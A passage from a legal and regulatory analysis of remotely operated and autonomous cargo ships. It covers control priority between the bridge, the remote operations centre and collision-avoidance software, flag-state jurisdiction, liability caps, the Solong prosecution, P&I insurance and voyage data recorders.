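| Normal: nobody objects | The officer on the bridge decides until the master takes over. The remote operator reports anything the bridge may not know. | The officer in the ROC decides until the master takes over. The other operators report what they know. |
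| Abnormal: someone objects or orders conflict | The officer's order stands, and the bridge can take control without the ROC's consent. The officer calls the master but does not wait to act. | The officer's order stands until the master gives another. The master's console has priority. |
| Abnormal: our ship must give way, and nobody has ordered a manoeuvre 12 minutes before the predicted collision | The software announces a manoeuvre and begins it. The officer or master can stop it with one action. | The same. |
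| Emergency: nobody responds, or the link fails | If nobody on the bridge replies aloud to an alarm within 30 seconds, the remote operator decides until the officer or master does. | If the link fails, the software completes the last order unless it detects a new danger, and keeps avoiding other ships. |

With crew on board, the remote operator would have to tell the officer about the radio promise but could not prevent the turn. The officer would still have to judge whether the turn endangered the fishing boat. The entry calls for a spoken reply to the alarm because a drowsy officer can silence it without looking at the radar.

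The 12-minute limit comes from the geometry of the encounter. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the ships are 4 miles apart when 12 minutes remain. If our ship takes a minute to respond and slows to 6 knots, the other ship will cross just over a mile ahead. An officer who prefers to turn has about three and a half minutes to stop the software and order a 60-degree turn that still gives a one-mile miss. A loaded tanker would need an earlier limit, so the flag state should ask each applicant for its own calculation instead of reusing the 12-minute figure.

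Surveyors can test every row of the table. IMO recommends that the test plan consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. Good examples would be opposite rudder orders from the bridge and the remote operations centre within the same second, or a request for control that nobody answers. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before certification so that they can try the rule before they have to use it.

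### A ROC in another country

In *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, Halog and Margat (2025) argue that a flag state cannot exercise effective control when the ship's remote operation centre (ROC) is in another country.

Halog and Margat argue from the wording of the convention that article 94 does not apply to a ROC, because the article belongs to the part on the high seas, which covers areas of sea, and a ROC is a building on land. They also conclude that ROC staff are not "crew", because they do not serve on a seagoing ship. They acknowledge that most scholars assume article 94 does apply, and that the dominant view of "crew" is broad enough to include people who do a crew's work from ashore.

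The majority's reading, that article 94 covers a master ashore, is the better one. The flag state must control the ship and ensure that its master is qualified, and da Luz notes that the convention does not make command legally depend on being on the bridge. If article 94 did not cover a master ashore, a Company could release the flag state from part of its duty by moving the master off the ship.

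It is harder to answer Halog and Margat's practical objection that a state can make rules for people abroad but needs the host country's consent to enforce them there. Officials can inspect an ordinary ship when it visits their ports, but a ROC stays where it is, and the host country could turn the flag state's inspectors away. IMO's Legal Committee generally supported using the ISM Code's approach, under which another government or a recognised organisation can certify a ship's Company wherever it is based. Halog and Margat reply that the people steering an ordinary ship are on board, within the flag state's jurisdiction, even if the Company's office is abroad.

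A flag state can still withdraw the ROC's certificate without entering the building. But withdrawal doesn't give the state access to the staff or equipment, and a ship already at sea may need that same ROC to reach port. The state's power over individual operators is also limited, because under article 97 only the country that issued a master's or officer's certificate of competence can withdraw it.

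Governments disagree about how serious a problem a foreign remote operation centre (ROC) poses. Halog and Margat cite a survey of 12 states by the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, in which some states saw no obstacle and others mentioned conflicting laws and enforcement difficulties. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Study on jurisdiction for Remote Operation Centres* announces a legal study of foreign ROCs by Iva Parlov. In a passage that Halog and Margat quote, Parlov concludes that a flag state will not always have effective control unless the ROC is on its territory or it has a special agreement with the host state.

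Such an agreement should be in place before approval and should let the flag state's inspectors arrive unannounced, question operators and copy data. The host state could still break it, so the ship also needs an approved way to operate without that ROC. Norway and six other countries have signed a North Sea agreement that provides for exchanging knowledge and information. Maritime Risk International's *Autonomous shipping agreement* describes the agreement's aim as simplifying operations within each country's own requirements. Neither description mentions a right to inspect a ROC abroad.

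### One ROC, several flags

DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that a remote operations centre needs certification from the flag state of every maritime autonomous surface ship it operates. A centre that runs three ships under three flags should therefore have three certificates and three safe manning documents. Each document might require one qualified operator on watch, and the same person could formally satisfy all three.

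Paragraph 5.9.4 of the MASS Code recommends a single master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every flag state that has issued one of the relevant manning documents. Any of these states can therefore block the plan, but the Code has no procedure for settling disagreements between them. If one state wants the bridge to have priority and another wants the remote operations centre to have it, operators may have to follow different rules for ships on neighbouring screens. The plan should at least require the operator's console to show which rule applies to each ship.

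It should also name who takes over the other ships when one needs the operator's full attention. In the Norwegian arrangement that SINTEF describes, one crew ashore can monitor several ships, and another crew takes responsibility if more than one has a problem at the same time. This helps only if the second crew can understand the situation quickly enough. In the example, the operator should hand over the other two ships as soon as our ship's alarm sounds, while those ships are still in open water, and then deal with the dispute.

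The approval can also become outdated. IMO gives the example of a ROC that is approved to control one ship and then adds a second, which may call for a review of the original assumptions. If a flag state withdraws a ROC's certificate, it should review the other certificates it has issued to that ROC. The Code does not recommend warning other flag states, although their ships may depend on the same staff and equipment.

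### A separate company running the ROC

Under paragraph 11.3, a separate business running a ROC may have its own certificates and its own safety management system, which supplements the Company's.

The two could easily conflict. The Company's manual might let the bridge take control at any time, while the ROC's manual requires operators to keep control until they have completed a handover checklist. Both rules sound sensible, and two auditors could approve them separately. In the example, the operator would still be completing the checklist while the officer tried to turn.

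IMO recommends that the ROC's certificate clearly establish how the two systems relate. The model certificate has spaces for the names of the ROC, its company and the ship, but none specifically for that relationship. The flag state should add a sentence giving the ship's task allocation summary priority over both manuals. The contract between the companies should contain the same sentence, because operators are more likely to have read their employer's instructions than another company's certificate.

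### A coastal state that requires a crew

Our uncrewed ship may also need to enter the waters of a country that insists on a crew. The coastal state has sovereignty over its ports and other internal waters, and Heidar explains that foreign ships have no freedom of navigation there. The state can therefore require a crew as a condition of entry.

A coastal state has narrower powers over ships only passing through its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Article 21 of the law of the sea convention prevents it from applying its own manning rules to them unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. The coastal state could argue that STCW is such a standard and requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place. The flag state could reply that it has accepted the ROC as a directly associated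 place. The coastal state has the stronger case for now, because the flag state's reply relies on a non-mandatory Code.

IMO left this unresolved when it adopted the Code. It urged governments to make it easier for compliant ships to operate, but also allowed for "any additional measures necessary" for safety in their own jurisdictions.

The Company can avoid the argument by putting a crew on board before the ship reaches those waters. Under the Code, the master should be on board if anyone else is, so sending only two deckhands to satisfy the coastal state would not be enough. Command, and with it the final say, would pass from the ROC to the master on the ship, and the crewed column of the table above would apply.

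The flag state should therefore approve a crewed mode, and a safe manning document that covers it, even for a ship that normally has nobody on board. The concept of operations should specify where the crew boards, far enough out for the new master to understand the traffic before it becomes busy. It should also include a plan for weather too rough for boarding, when the ship would probably wait offshore.

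### What Norway, the UK and South Korea have accepted

Norway is moving ships' jobs ashore one at a time. A remote operations centre (ROC) in Horten oversees the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two cargo vessels owned by the grocery group ASKO, *Marit* and *Therese*. The chief engineer's job was an early candidate. The technology company Kongsberg described a trial in which one engineer ashore would manage systems on all three ships, with the classification society DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority overseeing the tests. The ROC later supervised all three ships at once for the first time, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

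The crew of *Yara Birkeland* has shrunk from five to three, with a further cut to two planned, and Kongsberg reports that staff at the remote operations centre (ROC) can take over and steer the ship if necessary. This makes the ship a working counterpart to the crewed version of the example. But moving the chief engineer ashore does not test whether a remote navigator and a master can settle a dispute, because the chief engineer does not choose avoiding manoeuvres.

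In June 2026, Norwegian researchers in the SEAMLESS project demonstrated an autonomous voyage monitored by remote operators, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026). One SINTEF researcher says approval is difficult to get because the technology and rules are immature and nobody has done this before.

In the UK, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines "master" to include anyone, other than a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship". The definition does not specify where that person must be, so a master could probably work ashore under the existing definition. But "charge" might also cover a remote operator who is steering while the master is on board, in which case the ship could have two masters. The MASS Code recommends only one at a time. The third edition of the UK's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, includes specific rules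 for remotely operated unmanned vessels, but it covers vessels under 24 metres long, far smaller than the ship in the example.

South Korea's law on developing and commercialising autonomous ships, in force since January 2025, allows trials in designated waters with exemptions from some of the usual rules on ships and crews. The government can therefore try different arrangements before rewriting the general law, but who is in charge may then depend on the terms of each approval. In the Korean-led study of an unattended bridge on an ore carrier, the ship has a full crew, so its master would be away from the bridge but still on board.

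*Marit* and *Therese* also avoid most of the hard cases because they shuttle between Horten and Moss, where the ROC, the flag and the coast are all Norwegian. The MASS Code does not formally apply to them, because it follows chapter I of SOLAS, which covers international voyages. The ships' record is good evidence that a national authority can supervise a ROC on its own territory, but another flag state could not rely on it to approve a ROC abroad.

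### What classification societies add

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. A ship that passes is "in class", which insurers usually require. Many flag states also authorise societies to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf, and IMO recommends allowing this for MASS and ROC certificates. The same society may therefore check a ship against its own rules for the owner and against the MASS Code for the flag state.

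Delegating surveys to a classification society avoids duplicate work and gives small flag states access to expertise they could not otherwise afford. However, the shipowner pays the society and could switch to a competitor, and the society's surveyors are unlikely to conclude that their employer's rules are inadequate. The flag state can delegate the survey but keeps its duty under article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

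IMO partly addresses this conflict for bulk carriers and oil tankers by auditing the societies' construction rules. In May 2026, IMO confirmed that the rules of all 12 members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) still met its standards, according to DNV. The audits do not cover rules for autonomous navigation, so a flag state has to examine those rules itself.

DNV's notations show which functions are automated, how autonomous they are and where people control them. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) instead has one notation for autonomous functions and another for remote control, and its requirements increase with the risk of each function.

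| Question | DNV | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Where is control? | The notation distinguishes onboard, off-ship and hybrid control | Each operator station must be able to identify which system has control |
| Who can override? | The notation separates supervised from full autonomy but does not rank the bridge and the ROC | The notation does not rank them either |
| How does the system fail, and who checks changes? | IACS's common requirements for computer-based systems | The same common requirements |

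The officer in the example needs to know at once which station is steering, so ABS's rule on control is more useful there. DNV's notation is better for a flag state or charterer comparing ships. Neither label shows whether the bridge needs the ROC's permission to take over, so all of them still have to read the approved documents.

The common requirements, known as UR E22, sort computer systems by how dangerous a failure would be. More critical systems need more thorough failure testing and a documented process for later changes. IMO lists UR E22 among the standards for software on a MASS. UR E22 is a sound minimum for steering and propulsion systems, but a collision-avoidance planner can run without faults and still choose a poor manoeuvre.

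IMO recommends another survey after major modifications, such as software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Suppose an engineer lowers the planner's penalty for passing close to a fishing boat. The software may remain compatible, secure and stable, but our ship might now turn where it would previously have slowed down. The flag state should therefore specify that any change to the planner's penalties or deadlines counts as a major modification. Before the update goes live, the Company should repeat the crossing tests and tell everyone on watch what has changed.

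### What a certificate proves

The model certificate for a MASS states that its autonomous or remote functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". The surveyors who sign it will have seen the ship pass an agreed set of tests within the operational envelope that the applicant defined. These tests are useful evidence that an override works and that the ROC's equipment is compatible with the ship's. They are much weaker evidence of how people will behave, especially if an officer and a remote operator who have never worked together disagree in the middle of the night. Certified vessels can still have serious accidents. According to its flag state, the *Deepwater Horizon* had all the certificates it needed when it exploded in 2010.

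Annual surveys should include operational records. A surveyor could ask for every override and refused request for control since the last visit. If there are no overrides or refusals, the bridge and the remote operations centre (ROC) may work well together, or officers may be reluctant to interrupt the ROC.

A drill would help to tell which. IMO already recommends that a ship working with a ROC hold joint drills with it for emergencies and system failures. In one of these drills, the surveyor could have the ship's own officers and operators take the simulator test proposed earlier, in which the bridge and the ROC have different information.

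## Who is liable, and who is insured?

If our ship fails to give way and hits the other ship, our ship's owner normally has to pay for the damage, whether the decision came from the master, a remote operator or the software. Insurers cover most of the cost. The person who had the final say rarely pays anything, but can go to prison if somebody dies.

SOLAS forbids the owner to stop the master from ordering a turn for safety, but the owner still pays if the turn was negligent. This is practical because a master could not afford to repair a cargo ship, whereas the owner earns money from the voyage, chooses the equipment and can buy insurance.

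### How a court divides the damage

Many countries settle collision claims under the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910, reprinted by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide), which bases liability on fault. If only one ship was at fault, that ship's side pays. If both were, each pays in proportion to its fault, or half if the court cannot establish the proportions (article 4). If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, everyone bears their own losses (article 2). Article 6 abolishes legal presumptions of fault, so a claimant has to prove what the other ship did wrong.

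Suppose the collision costs our owner $4 million and the other owner $16 million, and a court puts 80% of the blame on our ship, the share that the High Court first gave *Ever Smart*. Our owner owes 80% of $16 million, which is $12.8 million. The other owner owes 20% of $4 million, which is $0.8 million. Our owner therefore pays the difference, $12 million.

The convention treats deaths and injuries differently from cargo losses. A dead sailor's family can claim the full amount from either ship's owner, who can then recover the other ship's share. A cargo owner can claim only 80% from our ship and must claim the rest from the other.

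Article 13 also covers damage that a manoeuvre causes without a collision. If our ship turned to starboard and the fishing boat ran aground while getting out of its way, the boat's owner could claim under the same rules. An officer who turns to avoid one expensive claim may therefore cause another.

### Remote operators and software

A shipowner is liable for the negligence of a remote operator it employs, much as it is for that of an officer on the bridge. Liability is less clear if a separate company employs the operator, because the law does not generally hold people liable for an independent contractor's negligence.

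Article 5 of the 1910 convention suggests an answer, because it makes a ship liable for its pilot's fault even if the law required the ship to take the pilot. An owner who has to pay for the mistakes of a pilot it didn't choose or employ would have little reason to refuse to pay for those of a navigator it hired. But article 5 mentions only pilots, so a court would have to extend it by analogy.

Liability for software is harder to assign because software cannot be negligent in the way an employee can. The MASS Code does not deal with legal liability. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* (2026) singles out accidents involving both human input and autonomous systems as an unsettled problem.

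A court could look for a human mistake that led to the bad manoeuvre, such as a careless test, a missed update or a supervisor who was not watching. If it found none, the other owner might have to bear the whole $16 million loss under article 2. The court could instead ask whether a competent navigator would have made the same manoeuvre and, if not, treat the manoeuvre as the ship's fault.

The second approach, judging the manoeuvre alone, is better. COLREG places its duties on vessels, and a crew cannot know who or what is steering the other ship. Under the first approach, an owner could reduce its liability by taking people off the ship. The second comes close to liability without fault, which the 1910 convention does not impose, but the claimant would still have to prove that the manoeuvre was poor. Courts have also long been reluctant to let owners blame machinery. In *The Merchant Prince*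 (1892), the English Court of Appeal refused to excuse a collision caused by jammed steering gear, because the owners could not show that it had been unavoidable.

The Comité Maritime International has been reviewing the 1910 convention since 2019, partly because of autonomous ships. It considered making collision insurance compulsory and letting victims sue insurers directly. According to *Liability* (2026), a policy paper from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI), insurers opposed both ideas, most national maritime law associations agreed with them, and the drafts from a May 2025 conference in Tokyo included neither. IUMI still fears that the Comité's group on autonomous ships could revive them. Insurers have an obvious interest in the outcome, and so do victims, who would most need the right to sue an insurer when the shipowner has no other assets.

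### The cap on what the owner pays

Our owner may not have to pay the full $12 million. The 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims caps an owner's total liability according to the ship's tonnage, as the barristers' chambers 12KBW's *Breaking the limit* explains. In states that apply the convention's 1996 protocol, the current cap on property claims is 1.51 million special drawing rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, plus 604 SDR for each ton between 2,000 and 30,000. If our ship measures 10,000, the cap is

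1,510,000 + 8,000 × 604 = 6.34 million SDR

or roughly $9 million. The other owner therefore loses about $3 million of what the court awarded. A separate cap, twice as high, applies to deaths and injuries.

Article 4 lifts the cap on liability only if a claimant proves that the loss resulted from the owner's "personal act or omission", and that the owner either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably happen.

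On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the Humber on England's east coast with over 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. *Solong* had been on a collision course at 16 knots for more than half an hour. One of its sailors, Mark Pernia, died. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* reports that a fire burned for days and destroyed the container ship.

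*Solong*'s owners admitted that the master had grossly failed in his duties but asked to cap their liability. The tanker's owners replied that someone senior must have known how dangerously he ran the ship. Mr Justice Baker (2026), in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, rejected this without a trial as speculation. He relied on an IMO resolution of 2021, under which the cap is "virtually unbreakable" and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant. The lawyers could find only one case in which an English court had broken the cap under the 1976 convention, and in that case the owner had arranged for his own ship to be sunk.

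The judge agreed with the tanker's owners on one point, holding that an owner need not have foreseen a collision with that particular ship if it knew that a loss of that type would probably happen. He also accepted that an owner could lose the cap by recklessly keeping a master known to navigate dangerously. But the person with that knowledge must be senior enough to count as the owner. The designated person ashore does not count merely by holding that post, since the job is to report to the decision-makers.

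The manager of a ROC is probably in the same position. Everyone in the control room may know about near misses that no one on the board has heard of, and the cap would then still apply. Software could make the owner's knowledge easier to prove, though, because the same planner may steer a whole fleet and reports of its mistakes reach the shore. If a director read that the planner kept turning towards fishing boats, realised that it would probably hit one and left it running, claimants would have the evidence that the tanker's owners lacked.

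### Claims against suppliers and the ROC's operator

After paying the other ship's owner, our ship's owner or its insurers may try to recover the money from whoever caused the mistake. If a separate company runs the ROC and its operator ignored the bridge crew, that company is the obvious target. The claim will depend mostly on the contract, which may exclude or cap the company's liability.

The software supplier can defend itself in more ways. It may argue that the planner worked as specified, or that the Company had lowered the planner's penalty for passing close to fishing boats. An owner who approved a setting after seeing the test results will struggle to argue later that it was defective.

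The other ship's owner is still $3 million short, so it may have a stronger motive to sue the supplier. The 1976 convention extends the cap to the ship's manager and operator and to anyone for whose negligence the owner is responsible. This covers an employed remote operator and probably a separate ROC company. A firm that only sold the software is probably not covered and could face an uncapped claim, but the claimant would have to show that the firm owed it a duty.

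The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for individuals to claim compensation. It treats software as a product and allows claims for death or injury caused by a defect without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would help a dead sailor's family but not the owner of a damaged cargo ship, because it does not cover property used only for business.

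### The prosecution of *Solong*'s master

Liability caps and insurance do not protect anyone from prison. On 2 February 2026 a jury in London convicted *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter for Pernia's death. Three days later the judge sentenced him to six years, of which he must spend at least four in custody.

Motin had been alone on the bridge. He told the jury that he had seen the tanker 8 miles away and planned to turn at about a mile. He said he then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, misread the stickers on the two buttons and concluded that the steering had failed. In a ruling on the facts in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) called this confusion a lie. One sticker showed a robot's head and the other a ship's wheel, and Motin had sailed with them for months. The judge thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout and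 had noticed the tanker only at about the moment of impact.

The finding that Motin had not told the truth shortened his sentence. By his account, he knew about the tanker but carried on at full speed without attempting an emergency stop or sounding the alarm, which the judge considered worse than failing to notice it.

A dispute between a bridge and a ROC could therefore increase the decision-maker's criminal exposure. If the officer has warned the master about the other ship, the master can't later claim ignorance of it. A considered decision that turns out to be wrong is still far from gross negligence, and a master who can explain the choice should be much safer legally than one who ignored the warning.

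Confusion over who has control may also be a better defence on a MASS than it was on *Solong*. The *John S. McCain*'s crew did lose track of which station was steering. Motin's defence failed because his equipment was simple and familiar, and because he could have stopped the ship even if he had lost the steering. A remote master whose commands no longer reach the ship may be unable to stop it.

The judge also gave Motin less credit for his previous good record because Motin routinely sailed with the bridge watch alarm off, knowingly breaching SOLAS. The alarm is meant to detect a watchkeeper who has stopped responding. Baker made no finding that it would have prevented the collision. A remote master who habitually silenced a ROC's alarms could expect similar treatment.

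### Which country can prosecute a master ashore

Motin is Russian, Pernia was Filipino, and *Solong* was registered in Portugal, according to the British Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026). Britain could try the case because of where the ships collided. The Law Society of Scotland's *When ships crash at sea* describes the location as well within the UK's coastal waters.

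Article 97 of the law of the sea convention would have prevented this if the collision had happened on the high seas. After a collision there, only the flag state or the person's own country may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". For *Solong*'s master, that would have meant Portugal or Russia.

Suppose that our uncrewed ship is registered in Portugal and collides on the high seas, and that its master is a Filipino working at a ROC in Britain. Article 97 would allow Portugal or the Philippines to prosecute. Britain could not, although the master, the witnesses and much of the evidence would be there. Halog and Margat argue that the high-seas articles do not apply to a building on land. If they are right, Britain could prosecute, and the master would lose the protection that article 97 gives a master at sea.

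The majority reading is better here too, because "in the service of the ship" describes a person's job, not their location. But it makes prosecution slower. Motin came ashore in the country that wanted to try him, whereas a remote master may never visit the flag state or the state whose waters the ship was in, so either might have to ask Britain to extradite the master.

*Law enforcement in autonomous shipping* proposes basing jurisdiction on where the ROC is, or having states agree on more flexible arrangements. The first option would give the case to the police who can reach the console. But it would also let a Company choose which state can prosecute it by choosing where to put the ROC, so the flag state should keep its power to prosecute.

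### What hull insurers and P&I clubs cover

Hull and machinery insurance pays for damage to the owner's own ship, and P&I cover pays for the owner's liabilities to other people. Liability for damage to the other ship is split, because traditional English hull policies cover three-quarters of an owner's collision liability and leave the rest to the P&I club. Of the $9 million our owner owes, the hull insurer would pay $6.75 million and the club $2.25 million, less any deductibles. Owners can also arrange for either the hull insurer or the club to cover the whole amount.

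In July 2026 the International Group of P&I Clubs confirmed that its members can pool liabilities from MASS, including ships with nobody on board. Through pooling, the clubs share the largest claims, which lets each club offer very high limits. Shipping Telegraph's *New insurance pathway opens by P&I clubs for autonomous vessels* reports that the clubs will treat the actions of ROC staff like traditional navigation, so a collision caused by the staff or by the system stays within normal cover. If the owner is liable, the club pays whether a person or the software made the mistake, so insurers have largely avoided a distinction that troubles lawyers.

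Stephenson Harwood's *De risking MASS* explains that ROC staff are not seafarers for P&I purposes. An operator hurt at work would claim on the employer's liability insurance, and a fire in the control room would fall under property insurance. The clubs normally cover a collision caused by a malicious cyber attack, but not the cost of repairing the owner's computers. They also exclude war and terrorism, which an owner has to insure separately.

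Whether a remote master counts as a seafarer may matter if the master is prosecuted. The Shipowners' Club's *2026 Club Rules* (2026) list inquiries and criminal proceedings under standard cover. A master ashore should ask in writing whether that cover extends to someone the club does not regard as a seafarer and, if not, who would pay for a lawyer.

Autonomous ships could already be insured before July. The Shipowners' Club's *Technology, risk and insurance* describes a specialist liability policy that the club introduced in 2018. Since July, large autonomous ships have been able to use the same mutual system as their crewed competitors. Gard, one of the biggest clubs, promises remotely operated ships the "exact same scope and limit of cover". Each club still decides which ships to accept.

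### How an owner can lose cover

An insurer usually can't refuse to pay just because the wrong person had the final say. Under the UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906, which governs many marine policies worldwide, an insurer can refuse a claim because of the owner's own wilful misconduct, but not because of the master's or crew's negligence alone.

Similarly, under a policy for a fixed period, the insurer can refuse to pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. A seaworthy ship needs competent people as well as sound equipment, so a MASS with an untrained remote operator or a broken override could well be unseaworthy. But an owner who honestly believed the override worked would keep its cover, unless the owner had suspected a fault and chosen not to ask about it.

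An owner can also lose cover by describing the ship inaccurately when buying the policy. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* tells members to answer "Not applicable" for a conventional ship with a full crew and neither remote control nor autonomous navigation. The ROC can steer the crewed version of our ship, so its owner should declare it as a MASS despite its full crew. The club's form uses IMO's old degrees of autonomy, which do not show whether the bridge or the ROC has priority, so an owner would be wise to volunteer that information.

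Stephenson Harwood expects clubs to examine the operational envelope, the fallback states, and the ROC's staffing and escalation procedures. It also expects them to ask about MASS Code certificates, even where no law requires them. IUMI's *Autonomous / unmanned transports* (2026) similarly makes insurability depend on proper industry standards, certification and classification. An owner who wants affordable cover may therefore need to follow a non-mandatory code.

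Sailing outside the envelope is riskier for the owner if the policy makes the envelope a condition of cover. Suppose the flag state has approved our ship's autonomous navigation only for visibility above 3 miles. If the Company leaves the software steering in fog that was forecast, the insurer has a good reason to refuse a claim. If fog forms unexpectedly and the ship enters its approved fallback state, the owner has done what the flag state asked, but a strictly worded condition could leave the ship uninsured until the fog clears.

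The UK's Insurance Act 2015 softens this. Cover resumes once the owner has remedied a breach of warranty, and an insurer generally cannot rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. But the parties may exclude these protections, and P&I clubs' rules often do. The owner should therefore ask for a sentence confirming that cover continues when a ship leaves its envelope unintentionally and follows its approved fallback procedure.

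Losing class can be worse, because standard English hull clauses then end the insurance automatically, or at the next port if the ship is at sea. Club rules also commonly require a ship to stay in class and keep its statutory certificates valid. These wordings predate remote operation, and it is uncertain whether they would apply if a flag state withdrew only the ROC's certificate. If they did, every ship that the ROC operates under that flag could lose cover on the same day, so owners should settle the point before the policy starts.

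### Testing AUTOSHIPMAN

The shipping association BIMCO (2024) adopted AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard contract for owners hiring a company to manage a remotely controlled or autonomous ship. It is a version of SHIPMAN, a contract widely used for ordinary ships. Haynes Boone's *AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and Certification for Autonomous Vessels in the U.K* (2025) notes that BIMCO had to rely on "assumptions and expectations" and expects to amend the contract once there is more experience to draw on.

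The management contract defines "Crew" to include ROC operators as well as the seafarers on board, but the operators may not be seafarers under the P&I policy. An owner who assumes that the usual crew insurance covers everyone the contract defines as crew could leave the operators uninsured.

The wide definition of crew may also reduce what the owner can recover. The 2009 edition of SHIPMAN (BIMCO, 2009) generally excuses the managers from liability for the crew's negligence unless the managers failed in their own duty to supply suitable people. AUTOSHIPMAN keeps SHIPMAN's liability framework, according to Haynes Boone. If it applies that exclusion to its wider definition of crew, the managers could owe the owner nothing for a collision caused by an operator they employ.

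The managers, the owner or a third party may provide the ROC, and the contract records who runs it. The contract also records the ship's operating area and limits, which depend on what the ROC and its network can support. The area and limits should match the approved operational envelope. If the contract allowed a wider area, the managers might send the ship where neither the flag state nor the insurer expects it to go.

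Clause 10(f) bears most directly on the final say. If the managers do not run the ROC, the owners must ensure that whoever does obeys the managers' orders. This makes sense in routine operations, because the managers may be responsible for the safety management system and can't run it if whoever runs the ROC ignores their orders.

In the crewed version of the crossing, suppose the master orders a turn to starboard while the managers' duty officer, worried about the schedule, tells the ROC to hold course. The clause appears to require the ROC to obey the managers, but regulation 34-1 of SOLAS forbids anyone to prevent the master from carrying out the turn. The regulation must prevail because a private contract can't authorise people to break the law. AUTOSHIPMAN also requires managers who run a ROC to comply with the flag state's laws. A court would therefore probably read the clause as covering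 only lawful orders.

But the court would do so long after the collision. The operator at the console has seconds to choose and may know only the employer's instruction to obey the managers. If the operator correctly obeys the master instead, the owners might seem to be in breach of clause 10(f), because it requires them to ensure obedience, not just to try. The managers' own duty is only to use "best endeavours".

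The clause also binds only the owners and managers, so a separate ROC company has to follow it only if its own contract contains a similar term. The parties should therefore add the same exception to both contracts: "In any matter of safety, the ROC shall obey the master, or the officer of the watch acting for the master, whatever the managers have ordered." This sentence works unchanged for an uncrewed ship, even if the master sits in the ROC and works for the managers.

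### The crossing with three endings

Suppose that, in the crewed version, the master believes the radio promise and orders the ship to hold its course. The other ship does not turn, and the two collide. Our ship should have given way and bears 80% of the blame. Our owner owes $12 million, limits its liability to about $9 million, and claims on its insurance. The remote operator's mistake about the radio call counts as the ship's, so it does not reduce the other owner's claim. If someone has died, prosecutors will ask why the master relied on an unconfirmed promise when the officer wanted to turn. Moving the master ashore would change who could prosecute but have little effect on who pays.

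In another ending, the master orders the turn in time, but the remote operator has control and refuses to release it. The other owner has the same claim as before, because our ship still failed to give way. It is no defence that one of the people in charge of our ship was right. The master has little to fear if the records show the order and the refusal. The operator could face prosecution for interfering, and for manslaughter if the refusal was grossly negligent and someone died.

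Our owner's insurers would then try to recover the money from the ROC company. They may be unable to if the contract excludes the claim or if the same policy insures both companies. If the refusal followed a standing instruction from our owner's directors never to give control to the bridge, the other side would try to break the cap. It would probably fail unless it could prove that the directors knew a collision was likely. Proving that the directors sincerely but foolishly believed the ROC always sees more would not be enough to break the cap.

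In the last ending, nobody is on board and the data link has failed. The software slows our ship just as the other ship's officer loses patience and slows too, so the two changes cancel out and the ships collide. If the court treats the software's manoeuvre as our ship's fault and again puts 80% of the blame on our ship, our owner owes $12 million before the cap. If both ships were at fault but the court cannot establish each ship's share of the blame, each owner pays half of the other's loss, so our owner owes a net $6 million. If the court finds no human mistake behind the manoeuvre and no fault on the other ship, our owner owes nothing and the other owner bears the whole $16 million.

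P&I cover does not remove this uncertainty, because a club pays only what its member legally owes. The master would be hard to convict for a manoeuvre that nobody could stop, even though the MASS Code makes the master responsible at all times. Prosecutors would have to find an earlier fault by the master, such as taking command knowing that the link often failed, and they might have a stronger case against whoever approved the software.

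## Which records can show who decided?

The recorder on an ordinary ship can show what the bridge ordered and which station was steering, but not what people said in a control room ashore or why software proposed a manoeuvre. Under the MASS Code, ships and remote operations centres should also keep records of remote operation and automated decisions. The Code does not recommend a common clock, though, and a clock error of 20 seconds can make the wrong person appear to have acted first.

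### What a voyage data recorder keeps

SOLAS requires many ships to carry a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) lists what a recorder installed since July 2014 should store.

The recorder logs the ship's position, speed and heading, as well as the water depth and all AIS data. It copies the radar and electronic chart displays, so investigators can see what the officer could see. Microphones cover every workstation on the bridge, and a separate channel records VHF radio calls.

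For the rudder and engines, the recorder stores the order, the response and the control station in use. The record of the control station matters most in a dispute between a bridge and a ROC. Without such an entry, investigators have to reason from the ship's movements, as the Court of Inquiry did when it inferred that the *Manawanui*'s autopilot was on.

A ship's voyage data recorder keeps at least the last 30 days of data in a long-term memory inside the ship, and at least the last 48 hours in each of two capsules. One capsule is fixed to the ship and can survive fire, impact and deep-sea pressure, and the other floats free if the ship sinks. The recorder may overwrite data older than these periods. Recorders from before July 2014 may keep only 12 hours, under IMO's earlier standard, *Performance standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)*.

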